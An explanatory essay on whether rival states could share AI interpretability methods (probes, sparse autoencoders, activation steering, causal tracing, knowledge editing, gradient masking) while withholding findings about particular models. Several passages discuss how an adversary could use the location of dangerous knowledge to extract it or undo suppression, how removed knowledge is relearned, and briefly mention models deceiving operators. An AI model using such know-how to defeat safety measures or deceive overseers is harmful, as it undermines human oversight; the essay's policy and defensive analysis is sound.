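# Sharing interpretability methods while withholding findings about particular AI models

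## What an interpretability result contains

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Researchers try to find out which internal quantities stand for which concepts, how the model combines them, and how its behaviour changes when someone alters them. This takes research because nobody writes a model's internals by hand. As Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers design the training process that produces a model's capabilities, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms behind those capabilities.

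Every country that builds such systems shares that ignorance. Some proposals for scientific cooperation between rival states, chiefly the United States and China, therefore include interpretability as a possible subject for joint work. Each side would share its techniques, benchmarks and theory but withhold what these reveal about particular deployed models, such as where a model stores dangerous knowledge. Whether anyone can separate methods from findings in this way depends first on what an interpretability result contains.

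### Weights and activations

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one conversation to the next. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that anyone who looks inside a model sees vast matrices of billions of numbers that somehow carry out important cognitive tasks. The weights are unlabeled, but anyone who has them can run, inspect and alter the model.

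Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes an input. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, has 32 layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of several thousand numbers. This list is a vector, usually written h, and can be pictured as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Changing the text moves the point but does not change the model's weights.

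An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as the models in Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights, so outsiders see only the model's inputs and outputs. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* describes two intermediate cases, in which a developer publishes the code for running a model but withholds the weights, or publishes the weights under a gated licence. The weights matter most for interpretability because anyone who has them can compute every activation on any text. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), open-weight models catch up with closed ones in capability within a few months.

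### Three ways of working on activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher runs texts with and without the property through the model and records the activation vector h at a chosen layer. The researcher then looks for a vector w such that the score w·h (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products) is high for texts with the property and low for the rest. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built such probes for truthfulness and for sentiment in three open-weight models. On texts not used for fitting, their best probes scored a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98% of the time. Building a probe requires read access to the activations at one layer for a fairly small number of texts. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) needed only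 fifty examples of each kind to train one.

Someone who builds a probe has already picked the concept. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding concepts that nobody picked. Its rationale is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, provided that each feature is active only rarely. The autoencoder is a separate two-layer network, and researchers train it on a large stock of activations while the model under study stays frozen. Its encoder turns h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder D turns z back into an approximation of h. Training minimises

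‖h − b − Dz‖² + λΩ(z),

where b is a constant offset, the squared term measures how badly the reconstruction misses, and λΩ(z) is a penalty on using many entries at once. Each column of D is then a direction in the model's activation space. Researchers label it by reading the texts on which its entry in z is largest. By this route, Amodei reports, Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. A sparse autoencoder requires read access on a far larger scale than a probe, and a good deal of computing power, because the autoencoder typically has more parameters than the layer it describes.

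An intervention changes the activations while the model is running. In the most common form, activation steering, the researcher picks a direction v and a strength α and replaces h with h + αv at some layer. Anthropic did something similar with Golden Gate Claude, amplifying the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The researcher can also edit through a sparse autoencoder by changing z to z′ and adding D(z′ − z) to h. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, recommends this form because it preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Interventions require write access, meaning that the researcher must be able to pause the computation, change the activations and let it continue. Anyone who holds the weights can do this, but the user of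 a closed model cannot unless the developer builds an interface for it.

Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions each give an imperfect picture of how a model works. A probe shows that information is present and readable at some layer, but not that the model uses it. Sparse autoencoders lose a lot of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature autoencoder worsened its predictions to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Interventions can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed the answer as intended, but through a pathway that had been dormant until the researchers intervened.

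Even within one model, there may be no single direction for truthfulness, because the direction that best detects a concept can differ from the one that best changes it. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions with side effects on unrelated text held equal, and found that the best probe for truthfulness shifted the models' answers only 21 to 64% as much as a cruder direction did.

### One method in two models

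The cruder direction in that comparison is the difference in means, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) lists as a widely used estimator. It takes one line:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the average activation over texts that have the concept, and μ₀ is the average over texts that lack it. Nothing in the formula is specific to a particular model.

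Suppose two models so small that each activation is a list of two numbers, and suppose the concept is "this text is in French".

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation, French text | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Mean activation, other text | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Difference in means | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |

In model A, the vector (2, 0) works as a probe. French text scores 2×3 + 0×1 = 6 on average and other text scores 2, so a cut-off at 4 separates them. A new text with activation (2.6, 1.2) scores 5.2 and counts as French. The same vector also works for steering. Adding it to an English sentence's activation of (1.2, 0.9) gives (3.2, 0.9), which is close to the French average of (3, 1). If the direction does what it appears to do, model A will now tend to continue in French.

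In model B, (2, 0) is useless as a probe, because the average French text scores 2×1 + 0×3 = 2 and the average for other text is also 2. Steering with it fails too. A sentence at (1.2, 0.9) again moves to (3.2, 0.9), which is further from model B's French average than before, because model B represents French in the second number and adding (2, 0) changes only the first.

Both models have a direction for French, and the same procedure finds it in each. The coordinates differ because nothing in training forces two models to put French on the same axis. The mismatch is greater in real models, where directions rarely line up with single coordinates. The lists of coordinates may also differ in length, in which case a vector from model A cannot be used directly in model B. Sadeghi and Becker could transfer directions between models only after estimating a map between the two spaces.

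In *CLaS-Bench*, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) ran what amounts to the French example at full scale. They averaged activations over ten million tokens per language in two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B, and added the differences between these averages to push the models' answers into a chosen language. Their score, out of 100, combines the share of answers in the right language with the relevance of those answers. For French, Llama reached 96.4 and Aya 97.1. But the researchers selected layer 20 and a strength of 5 for Llama, and layer 4 and a strength of 10 for Aya. Although both models have about eight billion parameters, someone who knew only the Llama settings would still have had to search for the Aya settings.

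The method may not work on the next model either. When the same researchers steered with a trained probe's direction instead of the difference in means, French scored 89.7 in Llama and 16.3 in Aya.

### The layers of a result

A result such as "French has a direction at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B" rests on several things, and a researcher could publish some of them without the others.

The most abstract part of a result is theory. The French example assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which is a claim about neural networks in general. Under this hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions and a concept's intensity as distance along its direction. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak version, that networks represent some concepts this way, from a strong version, that they represent all concepts this way. The success of probes and steering supports the weak version, but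 counterexamples in some models have refuted the strong one.

A method is a procedure that researchers can describe without referring to any particular model, such as the formula for the difference in means or the training objective of a sparse autoencoder. To find out which of two methods is better, researchers need a benchmark, which is a fixed test with a scoring rule. The benchmark from Gurgurov and colleagues has 70 questions in each of 32 languages, scored as described above. The questions and scoring rule contain no information about Llama or Aya, but a table of results does.

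An artefact is a file that a method produces from one model, such as the vector v, a trained probe or a trained sparse autoencoder. Artefacts exist only where somebody has made them. The language-steering comparison could include sparse autoencoders for just five layers of Llama, because only those were publicly available, and none for Aya, because none existed. A sparse autoencoder's contents also depend on its training text. According to Sharkey and colleagues, autoencoders trained on chat transcripts have a good feature for refusing harmful requests, which those trained on general text tend to lack. A sparse autoencoder can contain millions of features, each with its own direction, and nobody has looked at most of them, so releasing the file also gives others the material for findings that nobody has yet made.

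Findings come in two kinds. A general finding is a claim that some kind of mechanism exists in many models, without its location in any of them. For example, Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. Attention heads are the components through which a model draws on other tokens in the text. He compared nine training runs at each of four sizes of the Pythia models, a set of small open-weight models made for research. In all of the runs, the heads emerged at nearly the same point, after about two billion tokens of training.

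The heads emerged in different places, even between runs that differed only in their random starting point. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. Trott points out that heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so there is no reason to expect the first head of layer 3 to do the same job in two models. What head 1 of layer 3 does in a particular model is a model-specific finding, and so are the coordinates (2, 0) in model A.

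The line between general and model-specific findings is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Trott lists several respects in which mechanisms in different models might correspond: they might do the same job, sit at a similar relative depth, appear at a similar stage of training, connect to neighbouring components in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight space. A claim that holds in more of these respects is more informative about a model that nobody has examined. For instance, Gurgurov and colleagues found that language-specific information concentrates in the later layers of both their models. This finding is general by any reasonable definition and contains no coordinates, yet someone with a third model could use it to decide where to begin looking. A rule that permits general findings and forbids model-specific ones would have to specify how much information about location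 a general finding may contain.

It would also have to account for the links between the layers. Someone with a method and a set of weights can produce artefacts, and from those artefacts, findings, so what a reader can do with a published method depends on which weights the reader has. Someone who has the vector (2, 0) but no access to model A has nothing to add it to.

Amodei wants the whole scientific community, including Anthropic's competitors, to work on interpretability. He also wants export controls on chips to keep the United States and other democracies a year or two ahead of China, partly to give interpretability time to mature. In his essay, he treats interpretability as one body of knowledge and does not discuss how much of it should be shared with China. Separating it into theory, methods, benchmarks, artefacts, general findings and model-specific findings makes it easier to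 ask which parts a state could share with a rival and which it would want to keep.

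## The case for sharing methods and keeping findings, and the first objections

A state that helps a rival make its AI safer expects something in return. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons why rivals have cooperated on strategic technology. Some dangers cross borders, and no state can manage them alone. A state with a technical lead may gain from making its rival's equipment safer. Agreed procedures can make each side more predictable to the other, as under the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. And some projects, such as the International Space Station, cost more than one country wants to pay.

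Several of these reasons apply to interpretability. If a Chinese or American developer releases a model that deceives its operators, the damage could spread to other countries. A method for detecting deception inside a model would help either developer find the problem before release. Sharing the method would also make safety claims easier to believe, since a government has more reason to trust the other country's test results when its own scientists understand the test.

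Model-specific findings offer much less of this benefit. Knowing which layer of an American model carries some concept does not make a Chinese model safer because, as with the two directions for French, the Chinese developer would still have to search its own model. But the finding could help someone tamper with the American model. On this argument, a state that shares methods but withholds findings gives others most of the benefit while avoiding most of the danger.

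### Four risks of cooperating with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues name four risks that a state runs when it does AI safety research with a rival:

- The work may advance the global frontier, meaning the capabilities of the best AI systems anywhere, because some safety techniques also improve performance.
- It may help the rival in particular to catch up or pull ahead.
- It may expose sensitive information, including information about technologies other than AI. To estimate what AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for instance, researchers need to know that infrastructure in detail.
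- It may give the partner an opening to do harm, such as planting a backdoor in shared software.

They then rate four areas of research against these risks. Verification covers ways to check a claim about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much computing power a training run used. Protocols are written-down good practice, such as common standards for reporting incidents. Infrastructure means shared computers and software, and evaluation means testing what models can do. Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas for rivals. The parties can limit verification to claims that everyone already knows about, and protocols mostly codify knowledge all sides have.

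Interpretability is not among the four areas, and Bucknall and colleagues do not apply the same risks to it. Applying them gives different results for methods and for findings.

Methods carry most of the risk of advancing the frontier. When researchers use a technique to learn why a model fails at a task, they also learn what to repair, and they can use the technique on every model they build afterwards. A finding about one model is rarely as widely useful. It might be if that model is better than all others at something and the finding explains how, but knowing only where in the model a capability is located explains very little.

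How much a method helps a rival depends on what the rival already has. A Chinese laboratory gains nothing when an American one hands it a formula from a published paper, but it may gain a good deal from a method that an American company has kept to itself. Findings can also help a rival. If a developer has never disclosed the dimensions of its closed model, a rival can learn from a mention of "layer 60" that the model has at least sixty layers. It can also learn the width of those layers from a direction written out in full, because a direction is a list of numbers with one entry per dimension.

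Sharing methods while withholding findings is most useful for protecting sensitive information, because a formula, unlike a direction found in a model, doesn't describe any particular model. But methods need examples, which can be sensitive too. To build a probe for knowledge of nerve agents, a researcher needs texts that contain such knowledge, and a benchmark for comparing these probes would consist largely of such texts. Bucknall and colleagues make the same point about evaluation: testing a model's skill at cyber-attacks may require sharing sensitive material, while testing its tendency to produce false or biased content does not. A rule that allowed all benchmarks to be shared would therefore release some material that neither government wants to circulate.

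Opportunities for harm depend mostly on how the partners work together. Exchanging papers gives neither partner access to the other's systems. Joint experiments on a closed model would require giving the partner access to its activations. When partners write software together, one could deliberately introduce a flaw. For verification tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in the open and paying people who find bugs. Partners could do the same for interpretability software.

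So withholding findings mainly protects a state against exposure. It does little to stop a shared method from advancing the frontier or strengthening the rival, the risks that critics of technical cooperation stress.

Bucknall and colleagues come closest to stating the split themselves when they discuss evaluation. They suggest that rivals could work together on the theoretical basis of evaluation, because such foundational research is less likely to leak sensitive information about current AI systems. The same reasoning applies to theory in interpretability, such as whether networks represent concepts as directions. It applies less well to methods, because a method yields information about current systems as soon as someone with the weights uses it.

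They draw a similar line when they discuss how to protect model weights from theft. Each company's security measures must stay confidential, but countries could still agree on technical standards for them, as they have in cryptography while keeping their own implementations.

### What the Singapore reports recommend sharing

Two meetings in Singapore produced the closest thing to a joint position among Western and Chinese scientists. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the first, in April 2025, including researchers from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their list of research topics, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), marks some as "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would share widely out of self-interest. The contributors compare this sharing to how Boeing and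 Airbus collaborate on aviation safety while competing for sales.

The contributors cite Bucknall and colleagues for the idea of mutual interest and for several examples of it, and some people, including Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann, worked on both texts. The agreement between the two texts is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but it does show that scientists from both countries were willing to put their names to the idea.

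The 2025 contributors hope that interpretability will let researchers find and alter a model's representations of harmful concepts such as deception. They also see it as a way to check other safety methods, for example by testing whether a procedure for making a model "unlearn" a dangerous capability has worked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that by the second meeting, in May 2026, some leading developers were using interpretability to supplement their alignment tests and to monitor models while they run. It also says that it is unclear how far the new techniques improve on simpler ones.

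Neither report marks interpretability as an area of mutual interest in its passages on the subject, although the contributors say they do not mark every example. Those passages also do not treat methods and findings separately. The 2026 report says more generally that safety research is often of mutual interest "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property". A developer could well argue that findings about its own closed model fall under that exception, but it could say the same of an unpublished method.

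No public text from a government or from Track II talks (unofficial meetings between experts from rival states) appears to state outright that methods should be shared and findings withheld. The Track II dialogue between Western and Chinese academics that Bucknall and colleagues cite recommended research on verification. The idea extends arguments that people have made about related subjects.

One passage in the 2025 Singapore report, about tests for dangerous capabilities, gives reasons to do the opposite and share findings while withholding methods. A company or country that discovers that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse may want to tell others so that they can prepare, but methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities from a system could be sensitive.

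Elicitation methods can improve the systems they are applied to. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which raised performance on many tasks and later became part of the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A warning, by contrast, only has to convey that a danger exists, not how to bring it about. A finding that gives a location inside a model is more detailed than a warning, and someone with the weights could act on it.

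This suggests that classifying information as a method or a finding is an indirect way of judging what the recipient could do with it. The classification works for the difference in means and for a coordinate list, but not for a method that makes every model more capable or a finding that consists of a warning.

### Nuclear locks

Advocates of cooperation often cite a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's article *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), give two reasons why this was possible. Both governments saw that they would benefit from preventing accidental detonations, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information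 about the weapons.

The case resembles the proposed split in that the Americans could explain how to lock a weapon without saying how their own weapons worked.

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, instead attributes the success of the sharing partly to an existing history of contact between American and Soviet experts. American experts had no such history with their counterparts in China and Pakistan, and cooperation stalled although the circumstances otherwise tended to favour it. American policymakers also worried that firmer control over launches might make Pakistan's government feel able to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which would raise the overall risk.

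The two explanations have different implications for interpretability. If simplicity was decisive, the choice of method to share matters. The difference in means is easy to explain without showing anyone a model. Training a sparse autoencoder on a very large model involves many practical choices, and people usually learn to make them by working together on a real system. The more help the recipient needs, the harder it is to teach the method without showing the model.

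If prior contact was decisive, the prospects for sharing interpretability methods with China are better than they were for sharing nuclear locks. According to Bucknall and colleagues, researchers in the United States and China collaborate more than those of any other two countries. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers since 2017, when it overtook Britain, though most of those papers have no foreign co-author.

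The worry about Pakistan applies most directly to interpretability. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which may lead people to drive faster. A military that can inspect its models may put them into weapons systems it would otherwise have considered too unreliable. If the inspection method is only moderately good, as current probes and autoencoders are, accidents could increase. Withholding findings about American models would not reduce this danger, which comes from the recipient's confidence in its own models.

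The Open Skies Treaty is a smaller but more exact parallel. It permits only certified sensors with a resolution fixed in advance, so each country knows how much detail the other will see. A rule on interpretability findings would need a similar limit on detail. "Language-specific information concentrates in the later layers" gives little detail, while a layer number with a full list of coordinates gives a lot. The treaty's negotiators could state their limit as a property of a camera, but nobody has proposed an equivalent unit for findings about models.

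### Ciphers and keys

Cryptography seems to provide a cleaner model for sharing methods while withholding findings. The Advanced Encryption Standard, which protects much of the world's banking and internet traffic, is a published procedure. Cryptographers from many countries tried to break it before the American government adopted it, and this public testing is a large part of why people trust it. The only secret part is the key, a string of at least 128 random bits. An interpretability method is like the published procedure, and a finding about a particular model is like the key.

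The analogy fails because keys are random. Suppose that two people, A and B, choose 128-bit keys independently. Someone who learns A's key K_A still faces 2¹²⁸ equally likely possibilities for B's key, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them:

P(K_B = k | K_A) = P(K_B = k) = 2⁻¹²⁸.

Now let F_A be the layer at which model A carries some concept, and F_B the layer at which model B does. Developers train their models on overlapping text, with similar architectures and similar procedures, so there is no reason to expect

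P(F_B | F_A) = P(F_B).

In Trott's smallest Pythia model, for example, the heads that attend to the preceding token formed in the same layer or an adjacent one from one training run to the next, so knowing their layer in one run would have shown roughly where to look in another. Two models from different companies will have less in common than two runs of the same model. But if they are similar at all, the equation that makes it safe to reveal one key while relying on another no longer holds.

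Findings are also much easier to search for than keys. A model with 32 layers has 32 places to look, which amounts to five bits of secrecy instead of 128, and anyone with the weights can try them all. The direction within each layer has thousands of coordinates, but they can be computed from example texts by taking the difference in means. Withholding a finding therefore slows down someone who has the weights more than it stops them. In a closed model, the weights serve as the key, because an outsider without them can neither run the search nor use its result.

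The owner of a leaked key can also replace it in a moment. But a developer whose model's internals become known would have to train another model, perhaps on much the same data, and the new model might have similar structures in similar places.

### The objection that methods are sensitive too

The case so far assumes that sharing interpretability methods does little harm. RAND disputes this, arguing that many safety techniques are dual-use, and names three ways they can strengthen a rival.

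Some techniques serve either purpose directly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, can teach it Chinese Communist Party ideology as easily as values Americans would support. Other techniques can be repurposed. For example, a developer can train a model on a test designed to measure offensive hacking skills. And some research yields insights that later lead to more capable systems. RAND's example is interpretability, where discoveries have in a few cases inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI models that made them more efficient. Greater efficiency doesn't make models safer, but it helps developers with limited hardware, such as Chinese companies under American export controls.

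RAND does not name the designs, but one that fits the description is Hungry Hungry Hippos, or H3, which Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022. H3 is a state space model. Ordinary language models use attention heads, which compare every token with every earlier one and so need a lot of computation on long texts. State space models needed less computation but were worse at language. To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues tested them on small artificial tasks, including one they based on induction heads.

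Induction heads are attention heads that complete repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared earlier in a text, they help the model predict "Dalloway" when "Mrs" next appears. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic had described them earlier that year. Existing state space models were poor at recalling earlier tokens and comparing tokens across a text, so Fu, Dao and colleagues designed a layer that could do both. The new layer closed most of the gap to ordinary models on a standard measure of predicting text, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers did slightly better than an ordinary model of the same size. Mamba, a later and better-known design, builds on this layer.

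The example supports RAND's claim that such spillovers happen. Fu, Dao and colleagues drew on a general finding, that models learn induction heads and that these matter for language. They did not need a method for studying models' internals or the location of the induction heads in any particular model. The proposed split treats the general finding as theory, which each side would share, so withholding model-specific findings would not have affected this spillover.

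Interpretability researchers had argued about the problem in 2023, with no particular country in mind. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, supported interpretability research but wanted limits on sharing it. In *If Interpretability Research Goes Well, It May Get Dangerous* (2023), he urged researchers to share any understanding that could significantly advance the frontier only within a network of people who had committed not to use it for that purpose. He accepted that this would slow the research.

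Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan replied a few weeks later, in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), that no general rule would work. They proposed weighing how much each piece of work helps make AI safe against how much it could help make AI more capable. They thought researchers should openly publish work with little potential to advance capabilities, and share the rest first with a few trusted people and organisations. Open publication helps a young field by attracting newcomers and letting outsiders find mistakes.

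Both sides in that exchange judged work by what readers could build with it, not by whether it was a method or a finding. By that test, a general insight like the one behind H3 is more dangerous than a list of coordinates from an old model. Their remedy, sharing within a circle of trusted colleagues, would also work badly between rival states. It depends on promises about how people will use what they learn, and neither Washington nor Beijing could easily check whether the other's laboratories kept them.

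RAND considers one reply to its own objection. The reply is that secrecy would only delay China's researchers, who are highly skilled and will probably discover most of the same things eventually. RAND grants that this is partly true but answers that a lead of even a few months could be important, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. The 2026 Singapore report offers some support for that answer. It estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by three to twelve months, so a delay of a few months would be a large part of the gap.

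The United States cannot publish a method and also withhold it from China, so delaying China would require American researchers to keep methods from most of their colleagues, as well as from allies, students and independent critics. That loss may be justified for an unpublished technique that clearly makes models more efficient. It is hard to justify for the difference in means or the standard training objective of a sparse autoencoder, which are already public.

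How much leaks in practice is uncertain. H3 is a real case, but RAND mentions only a few. The 2026 Singapore contributors doubt that new interpretability techniques do much better than simpler ones at finding and fixing flaws. If they are right, the new techniques are probably not yet much use for building stronger models either, and the benefit of sharing them also looks smaller. Both the benefit and the danger would grow if the field succeeded, so an agreement that looks harmless today might need revising just when it became valuable.

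RAND itself recommends mostly avoiding technical subjects and talking instead about risk management, "red lines" beyond which a system's behaviour should cause alarm, and incident reporting. It thinks the United States has something to learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's regulations on AI systems at the time required some form of it.

### Talks between the two governments

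Official contact between the United States and China on AI is recent and has mostly not covered research. According to Bucknall and colleagues, AI first became a topic for the two countries' leaders in 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met. The governments held a dialogue dedicated to AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two leaders agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

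The next large step came after Donald Trump's summit with Xi in September 2026, when the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China Agree to "Super Intelligence" Dialogue amid AI Tensions*, 2026). The Chinese statement calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Express Tribune, *China, US Agree on Trade, AI Cooperation*, 2026). An incident channel is close to what RAND recommended. It carries reports of what AI systems have done, and neither side has to explain an interpretability method to use it.

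## What someone could do with knowledge of where a model stores dangerous information

The place where a model stores dangerous knowledge is the obvious example of a finding to withhold. Suppose a developer discovers that most of its model's knowledge of dangerous viruses sits in a few middle layers. An adversary who learned this might target those layers to extract the knowledge, or to undo the developer's attempts to suppress it. How realistic this is depends on what researchers mean by a location and whether knowing it helps anyone change the model.

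### Causal tracing

Much of the work on locating knowledge goes back to causal tracing, a procedure that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They worked on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and is tiny by current standards. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should continue with "Seattle". To find out which activations carry that fact, they ran the model three times:

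1. In the clean run, they gave the model the sentence and saved every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the numbers that stand for "Space Needle" before these reached the first layer. With the subject obscured, the probability of "Seattle" fell.
3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but overwrote the activation at one token and one layer with the value saved from the clean run. The later layers then computed as usual.

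If "Seattle" becomes likely again in the restored run, the overwritten activation must have carried information about the fact. Its indirect effect is

IE = P_restored(Seattle) − P_corrupted(Seattle).

The total effect, P_clean − P_corrupted, is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.301, its indirect effect would be 0.300. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer maps where the fact passes through the model.

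Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. Their contribution peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention heads at the same token. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers store facts about a subject and retrieve them when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

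To check this, they tried to change a fact where they believed the model stored it. Their editing method, ROME, treats one weight matrix W in a middle layer as a lookup table in which a vector k representing the subject retrieves a vector v representing what the model has learned about it. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME computes a v that produces the answer "Paris" and changes W just enough that Wk = v. On a standard test, the edited models gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Further training one layer on the new answer achieved 99.6%, but ROME was better at carrying the change over to rephrased questions without disturbing other facts.

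### Whether a location shows where to edit

ROME's success seemed to confirm that the way to change a fact in a model is to find it first. Hase and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion weights and 28 layers. They traced 652 facts that the model completed correctly, then used ROME to overwrite each fact at nine layers, one at a time. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit should work best in the layers where tracing found the fact.

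Tracing a fact to a layer did not predict that editing that layer would work better. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the traced effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Layer 6 is a good place to edit almost any fact, including the many that tracing locates in layers 16 to 20.

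Someone interested in dangerous knowledge would more likely want to erase or strengthen a fact than replace it. Hase and colleagues tried both, along with two other variants of the task and three more editing methods, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that information about a subject builds up from layer to layer, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute.

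These were simple facts, such as which country a university is in. Skill in virology requires combining many facts, and tracing might be a better guide to editing there, or in models much larger than GPT-J. Hase and colleagues think interpretability will probably help with editing at some point. Their result also doesn't apply to directions. Someone who has a model's direction for French can use it to steer the model immediately, whereas knowing a traced layer doesn't tell them how to change the model. The result is a reason to worry less about revealing the layer in which a model stores a fact, but not about revealing directions.

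### Choosing the location during training

Causal tracing looks for knowledge after training has put it somewhere. More recently, researchers have tried to choose the place in advance so that they can delete the knowledge later. In ordinary training, every text produces a small correction to every weight. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, blocks some of these corrections depending on the text. In a simple version, the change that text x makes to weight θⱼ is

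Δθⱼ = −η · mⱼ(x) · ∂L(x)/∂θⱼ.

Here L is the model's prediction error, η sets the size of the step, and the mask mⱼ(x) is 1 if this text may change this weight and 0 otherwise.

Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights and confined what it learned from predicting the word "California" to a single coordinate of its activations in layers 6 to 18. After training, that coordinate also responded to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not routed those words to it. This effect, which they call absorption, matters because developers cannot label every dangerous document, and what a model learns from the unlabelled ones tends to end up in the same place as what it learns from the labelled ones.

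Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), several of them at Anthropic, developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and, in each layer, reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. On a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

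They then tried to teach biology to the model again, and to other models that lacked the subject for other reasons. The table shows how much biology text each model needed to predict such text as well as a model trained on everything.

| Why the model lacked biology | Text needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning applied after ordinary training | 13 million tokens |
| Training data without biology articles | 85 million tokens |
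| Training data also without medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Biology made up about 137 million tokens, or 3.7%, of a corpus of 3.7 billion. Relearning the subject after selective gradient masking therefore took about two-thirds as much biology text as the model had originally seen. Knowing exactly which weights the developer had deleted would not have shortened the relearning. Training with the method took 5 or 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance. The experiment shows that the method can work, but the models were very small and Wikipedia's biology articles are harmless, so it doesn't show that the method would keep weapons knowledge out of a commercial model.

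A successor from July 2026 comes somewhat closer to that. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each sensitive subject its own small module beside the main feed-forward block of every layer. The layer's output is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in),

where E₁ is the main block, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 or 0 depending on whether the developer has switched that module on. They used four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. One training run could then serve a virologist and an anonymous member of the public with different versions of the same model.

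The models ranged from 50 million to five billion weights. Roland and colleagues scored each model's ability in a subject as the fraction of an ordinary training run that would give the same prediction error, so 1 means no loss of ability. When they labelled only half of the training data, models with the sensitive modules switched off scored 0.60 on the removed subjects. Models trained with the labelled documents filtered out scored 0.85, because they still learned from the unlabelled ones. A score of 0.60 is still far from zero, partly because a model that learns to predict ordinary English can also predict much of a virology paper. When every document was labelled, switching off the modules worked about as well as filtering.

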